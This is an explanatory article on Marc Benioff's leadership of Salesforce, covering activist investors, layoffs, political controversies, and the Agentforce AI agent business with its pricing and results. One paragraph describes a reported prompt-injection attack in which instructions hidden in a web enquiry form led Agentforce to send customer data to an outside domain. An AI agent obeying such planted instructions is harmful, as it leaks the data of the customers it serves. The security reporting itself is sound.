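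This is good evidence that Benioff is willing to act on bad news, and it put money directly into employees' pay. It was also cheap, costing less than 0.1% of the company's revenue for fiscal 2017 alone. A comparison of people in similar jobs can't show whether women have a fair chance of getting the better-paid jobs.

The Indiana dispute was riskier. In March 2015 the state passed a Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which critics feared would let businesses turn away gay customers. Benioff announced Salesforce would cancel all programmes that required its employees or customers to travel there. The company had a large office in Indianapolis, so the decision was more than symbolic. Within about a week, the state amended the law so businesses could not use it to refuse service because of sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2016 Benioff threatened to reduce investment in Georgia over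 a similar bill, and the governor vetoed it.

Benioff's supporters can fairly say that he used the company's influence to protect employees and customers, and that he acted early. But Apple's chief executive and several large Indiana employers also objected to the Indiana law, so nobody can say how much difference he made. Critics argued more broadly that a company should not use jobs and investment to overrule elected legislators. Supporters of gay rights might find this argument more persuasive if an executive they disagreed with used the same tactic.

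### Activist investors and the 2023 job cuts

In October 2022 the activist investor Starboard Value disclosed a stake in Salesforce and criticised its mix of growth and profitability. Activist investors buy shares to press for changes in how a company is run. By February 2023 ValueAct Capital, Elliott Management, Inclusive Capital and Third Point had also taken stakes. Activists pressed for higher profit margins and an end to costly acquisitions. Salesforce had paid about $28 billion for Slack, a workplace messaging service, in 2021.

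On 4 January 2023 Benioff told staff that Salesforce would cut about a tenth of its workforce, or some 7,000 jobs. He wrote that the company had hired too many people during the pandemic, and he took responsibility for it. He then discussed the cuts on a two-hour call with all employees, which he later admitted was a "bad idea".

Benioff also made concessions to the investors. ValueAct's Mason Morfit got a board seat under an agreement that Salesforce disclosed on 27 January. On 1 March the company said it would disband the board's acquisitions committee and increase its share buyback programme to $20 billion. Elliott had nominated its own candidates for the board, but withdrew them later that month.

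The activists were probably not the only cause of the job cuts. Salesforce's workforce had grown from about 49,000 in January 2020 to almost 80,000, which supports Benioff's explanation. In a 2023 letter to shareholders, Washington, then Salesforce's lead independent director, described efforts to "accelerate the work already underway" on profitable growth. The company had already announced its first share buyback in August 2022, before Starboard appeared. But the activists very likely made the changes faster and deeper.

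Their influence has lasted, and Morfit now chairs the committee that sets Benioff's pay. Salesforce's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 3.3% in fiscal 2023, when severance costs depressed it, to 20.1% in fiscal 2026. In March 2026 the company began buying back another $25 billion of its shares. But it has also resumed large acquisitions, buying the data-management company Informatica in November 2025. The share price has not risen with profits. Boardroom Alpha, a governance data firm, listed a three-year shareholder return of −0.9% alongside its copy of the August 2026 filing.

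Benioff's critics say the job cuts exposed the limits of stakeholder capitalism. Salesforce had long called its staff its "ohana", a Hawaiian word for family, and in the fiscal year that ended with the cuts it spent about $4 billion buying back its own shares. In his defence, a company that serves its employees can still have too many of them, and the severance was generous, with workers in the United States getting nearly five months' pay or more. Even so, the buybacks are hard to reconcile with *Trailblazer*, because Salesforce could have kept more people for longer by sending less money to shareholders. It made further cuts to its support staff in 2025, when AI agents took over some of their work.

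### The National Guard

Benioff made his most damaging political remark in a New York Times interview published on 10 October 2025, days before Dreamforce. He praised President Trump and said he would welcome National Guard troops in San Francisco, his home city, because it was short of police. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, and the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, objected. Ron Conway, a prominent technology investor, resigned from the board of Salesforce's foundation.

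Benioff apologised on 17 October. He said he had listened to residents and local officials, no longer thought the Guard was necessary, and had made his earlier comments out of caution about the conference. He had already raised concerns about crime in 2023, when he repeatedly called for the city to spend more on police. But the argument in *Trailblazer* depends on chief executives understanding what their communities want, and Benioff had badly misjudged his own.

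Benioff helped limit the damage later that month, when he and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, asked Trump to call off a plan to send federal agents to the city, and Trump did. The Benioffs also gave $100 million that month to the children's hospital in Oakland that bears their name. He doesn't seem to have permanently lost his local standing over the episode. ABC7 News' *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff touts AI for all* (2026), an interview from the next Dreamforce, introduced him as one of San Francisco's "biggest champions".

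## What is his AI strategy at Salesforce, and is it working?

Benioff's strategy is to sell AI agents to the companies that already keep their customer records with Salesforce. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks in other software as well as answer questions. Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, has grown fast. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscription contracts in force, passed $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. But that is only about 3% of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. Total revenue is growing faster than it was a year ago only because Salesforce bought Informatica.

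### From Einstein to Agentforce

Salesforce launched Einstein, its first AI brand, in September 2016. Einstein used a company's own records to predict things such as which sales leads were most likely to buy. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Salesforce added Einstein GPT, which could draft a salesperson's emails, and later a chat assistant called Einstein Copilot. With all of these tools, an employee still did the work or at least approved it.

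Benioff presented Agentforce in September 2024 as a break with such assistants. He mocked Microsoft's Copilot as a new Clippy, the paper-clip helper in old versions of Office, although Salesforce had been selling its own Copilot that year. He also set a goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025. That December, Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) reported 9,500 paid Agentforce deals. Reaching the goal would have required an average of more than 100,000 agents per deal.

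### How an agent handles one request

Suppose a shoe shop uses Agentforce on its website, and a customer asks to have her boots sent to her office instead of her home.

1. Agentforce matches her message to one of the topics that the shop's staff have set up, such as deliveries. Each topic comes with written instructions and a list of actions the agent may take.
2. It fetches the relevant data, including her order and the shop's delivery policy. Without these, a language model could only give a general answer or make one up.
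3. It sends the message, the data, the instructions and the list of actions to a language model. The model returns either a reply or the name of an action with the details filled in, in this case the order number and the new address.
4. Ordinary software checks that the agent has permission to make the change, and can apply fixed rules, for example that the parcel must not have left the warehouse. If everything is in order, it updates the record.
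5. The result goes back to the model, which then writes a reply or picks another action.
6. If the customer asks for a person, or the request falls outside the agent's topics, Agentforce passes the conversation to an employee, with the transcript so far.

Salesforce has an advantage in AI because it already holds the customer records and the rules on who may see or change them. Any company can pay to use a language model.

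### How reliable the agents are

Most of the published success rates come from Salesforce. In February 2025 the company said the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to a person. The other 14% could include customers who gave up.

Salesforce's researchers got much worse results on a harder test. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang and colleagues gave leading language models typical sales and service tasks in a simulated company. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange, but only about 35% when they had to ask the user for missing information. They also rarely recognised that they should keep some data confidential. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are now a better guide to where agents tend to fail than to how often.

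Customers ran into similar problems. The Information reported in December 2025 that the home-security company Vivint had instructed its AI agents to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but they sometimes didn't, for no clear reason. Vivint and Salesforce solved this by adding a fixed rule that triggers the survey. Salesforce has since given customers more ways to combine language models with such rules. The rules make agents more dependable, but also more like the conventional automation Salesforce sold before.

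Security is a separate problem. In September 2025 the security firm Noma showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a web enquiry form. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the hidden instructions and sent customer data to an outside domain. The domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted sites, but its registration had lapsed, and Noma had bought it for $5. Permission checks did not prevent this, because the agent was allowed to read the data it sent. Salesforce then fixed the flaw.

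*Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, an August 2026 TechRadar article on a report about Salesforce's customers, found that many of them were unsure whether their data was ready for agents. That is a serious obstacle because an agent that reads an out-of-date address will send an order to the wrong place, however good its language model is.

### What agents do to per-seat pricing

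Because Salesforce charges per seat, it loses revenue if its customers need fewer employees. Suppose a company has 100 support staff and pays $175 a month for each seat, or $210,000 a year. If AI agents allow it to cut 44 of those jobs, Salesforce loses $92,400 a year.

Salesforce could make up the lost seat revenue by charging for the agents. It first priced Agentforce at $2 per conversation, so it would need 46,200 conversations a year, or between four and five per working day for each employee who left. Support workers usually handle more than that, so an agent could bring in more than the seat did. With agents, unlike seats, Salesforce competes for the money that companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software.

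But this works only if the customer buys its agents from Salesforce. The customer could instead buy them from a rival such as Bret Taylor's Sierra, or build its own on a model such as Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce would then lose the seats and get little in return. Competition also pushes down the price. Fin, a rival that Salesforce has since bought, charged 99 cents for each conversation its agent resolved.

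Salesforce has changed its pricing several times. In May 2025 it added a charge of 10 cents per action, which suits tasks that involve no conversation, and it also sells agents for a fixed monthly fee per employee. StatementDog's *賽富時 (CRM) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a bilingual transcript of the December 2025 earnings call, covers a broader agreement that gives large customers wide use of the AI products, and an option to convert employee licences into other products if a customer's workforce shrinks. The option protects Salesforce's revenue until the contract comes up for renewal. Benioff said in August 2026 that customers variously preferred to pay per user, per agent, by consumption or by outcome, according to Millward (2026) in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*.

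Benioff rejects the idea that agents will make CRM unnecessary. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* reported that in December 2025 he called the threat to Salesforce's core business a "false narrative". He argues that agents need accurate records and clear permissions, so they will use CRM more than people do. In August he told investors that agents' use of Salesforce's applications through two common technical routes had grown sixfold. Millward also reported his claims that customer losses were near a record low and that nine of the top ten AI companies had more than quintupled their spending on Salesforce.

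The low customer losses are better evidence than the sixfold rise, because one agent can make thousands of requests without anyone paying for another seat. But losses would be slow to show up, because Benioff said in December 2026 that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of every size. A customer with two years left can't leave yet, whatever it thinks of agents.

### ChatGPT, Claude and the stake in Anthropic

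Salesforce now lets people use its data without opening its applications. In August 2026 it announced "Claudeforce", a partnership with Anthropic. The first product is a plug-in that gives Claude 37 ready-made sales skills, such as updating the list of deals in progress. "ChatGPTforce" followed on 2 December and does much the same for OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that salespeople will be able to update their deals by talking to ChatGPT. A Salesforce executive said customers' existing permissions would still apply.

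These links are a sensible gamble. If salespeople prefer to work in Claude or ChatGPT, Salesforce is better off supplying the data than being left out. But they could come to see Salesforce as a database behind someone else's product, which would make it harder to charge a high price per seat. Benioff, however, thinks customers will care as little about which model they use as they do about which network cables they use, and that most of the value will be in the applications.

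Salesforce's venture arm joined Anthropic's funding round in May 2023 and has invested again since, so Salesforce would gain something if model makers such as Anthropic took business from software companies.

### Buying more agents

Salesforce has agreed to spend nearly $12 billion on three companies in 2026.

| Company | What it sells | Price | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin (formerly Intercom) | AI agents for customer service | $3.6 billion | Completed |
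| Braze | Marketing software | About $5.6 billion | Agreed in October |
| Cresta | Customer-service automation | $2.7 billion | Agreed in November |

When it announced the Fin deal in June, Salesforce (2026) said that Fin's agent answers customers by chat, email, phone and other channels, and that Fin's own model, Apex, which runs the agent, resolved more support requests than the leading general-purpose models. Benioff said that Fin would "complement Agentforce". It may, since Fin has its own model and many smaller customers. But Agentforce was also used mainly for customer service from the start, and Salesforce would have had less reason to buy two more customer service companies if Agentforce had been clearly ahead.

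### The results so far

Salesforce reported its results for August to October 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, on 2 December.

| | Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.26bn | $11.63bn | +13% |
| Revenue without Informatica | $10.26bn | $11.16bn | +8.8% |
| Operating margin | 21.3% | 22.8% | +1.5 points |
| Net income | $2.09bn | $2.03bn | −2.5% |
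| Earnings per share | $2.19 | $2.47 | +13% |
| Free cash flow | About $2.2bn | $1.47bn | −33% |

Informatica, which Salesforce bought in November 2025, contributed $470 million of the latest revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew about 8.8%, and slightly less if Fin is also excluded. A year earlier, before it owned Informatica, Salesforce (2025) reported 9% growth. Two years of Agentforce have therefore not sped up underlying growth.

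Agentforce's growth makes this more worrying. Its ARR rose 240% in the year to July 2026, which implies an increase of about $1.1 billion. If Agentforce added that much while underlying growth stayed about the same, either the rest of the business must be growing more slowly, or customers must be paying for agents with money they would otherwise have spent on other Salesforce products. Benioff could reply that underlying growth would have fallen without Agentforce, and the figures are consistent with that too.

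Profit fell because of items outside operations, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of investments, even though the operating margin improved. Earnings per share still rose because buybacks had reduced the number of shares by about 14%.

The shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Wheatley attributed the drop to Salesforce's revenue forecast for the next quarter, $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion, which was below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected. The forecast implies that growth will slow from 13% to between 8% and 10%, mostly because Informatica was already part of Salesforce for most of the same quarter last year, so it will add less to growth. Underlying growth looks much the same as before, and investors seem to have hoped that AI would raise it.

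### The missing revenue figure

The December results also contained no ARR figure for Agentforce, although Salesforce had published one in each of the previous four quarters. Faisal (2026) reports this in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, citing the news site Semafor. Salesforce instead emphasised Agentic Work Units, its count of tasks completed by its AI agents and features, and reported 7.2 billion for the quarter. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) gives the same figure and notes that Salesforce had restated the earlier figure, 4 billion, so the company had changed how it counts these tasks.

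Salesforce gave no detailed reason for dropping the figure, according to Faisal. Companies often stop publishing a number when it becomes less flattering, but the figure may also have become harder to calculate. Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licences that customers already buy, which makes it hard to say how much of a payment is for Agentforce. The company gave a similar reason for merging its revenue lines into two broad categories in 2026, saying that Agentforce was now "deeply embedded across every application" (Salesforce, 2026).

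The task count can't replace the revenue figure. In the second quarter, three months' worth of the $1.5 billion ARR came to roughly nine cents for each of the 4 billion tasks. At the same rate, third-quarter ARR would have been about $2.7 billion. Salesforce would probably have wanted to publish a number like that, so revenue very likely grew more slowly than use, as one would expect if customers are getting more AI within their existing licences.

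Salesforce has also started to use the Agentforce name less. In 2025 it renamed its main products after Agentforce, so that Sales Cloud became Agentforce Sales, and Benioff told Business Insider that he might rename the company. *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the company removed the word from the names of its top products in September 2026, a week before Dreamforce. Sales Cloud got its old name back. This is probably weak evidence about sales of the agents, but customers have had to learn two sets of names in about a year.

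### The cuts to support staff

Benioff's best-known example of what agents can do is his own support department. In a podcast released around 1 September 2025, he said he had cut it from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". By then, agents were handling about half of customer conversations.

He had sounded very different that July at a United Nations conference on AI, where he said he kept asking other chief executives what AI they were using to justify large layoffs, and that AI helped workers but did not necessarily replace them. Salesforce must have been well into the reduction by then, so he gave a misleading impression of what was happening at his own company. Still, he might have been talking about office work in general, and support is one of the easiest jobs to automate.

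After the podcast, Salesforce said AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, so it no longer needed to fill every job that opened up. It said it had moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and other customer-facing work. That is well short of 4,000, and Salesforce did not say how many of the others had resigned and how many had lost their jobs.

Some economists suspect that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that AI is a more appealing explanation to investors than weak demand or earlier over-hiring. There are good reasons to suspect Salesforce of this, because it had over-hired during the pandemic, was under pressure to raise its margins, and sells the product it credits with the savings. But it had used agents longest in support, and the 44% cut in support staff roughly matches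 the agents' share of conversations. AI was probably one cause of the cut, but not the only one. Agents tend to take the simplest questions, so handling half of the conversations would not normally remove half of the work.

### His views on AI risk and regulation

Benioff is enthusiastic about AI products but sceptical of the larger claims made for the technology. On a podcast in 2025, he said he distrusted anyone who talked about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) and that the public had been oversold on it. His main worry has been harm to users. At Davos in January 2026, he told CNBC that some AI models had become "suicide coaches". He said governments had let social media grow without regulation and were repeating the mistake with AI. He also criticised the American law that protects internet companies from liability for what their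 users post.

By September he was more cautious about regulation. He dismissed fears of extinction in his interview with Herrera, just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over them and while Altman and Amodei were using Dreamforce to call for AI developers to pace their work. Benioff declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies. He preferred product liability, and suggested a public ranking of companies by their ethics. He also argued that the companies must hold themselves responsible because only they know what is happening in their laboratories. But that is also a good argument for outside inspection, since a ranking is little use if nobody else can check it, and people usually sue only after someone has been hurt.

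He has a commercial interest in AI rules and liability. Salesforce invests in AI developers and builds products on their models, so rules that delayed new models could cost it money. Liability could also be expensive, because a customer harmed by an Agentforce agent might sue Salesforce rather than the company that made the model.
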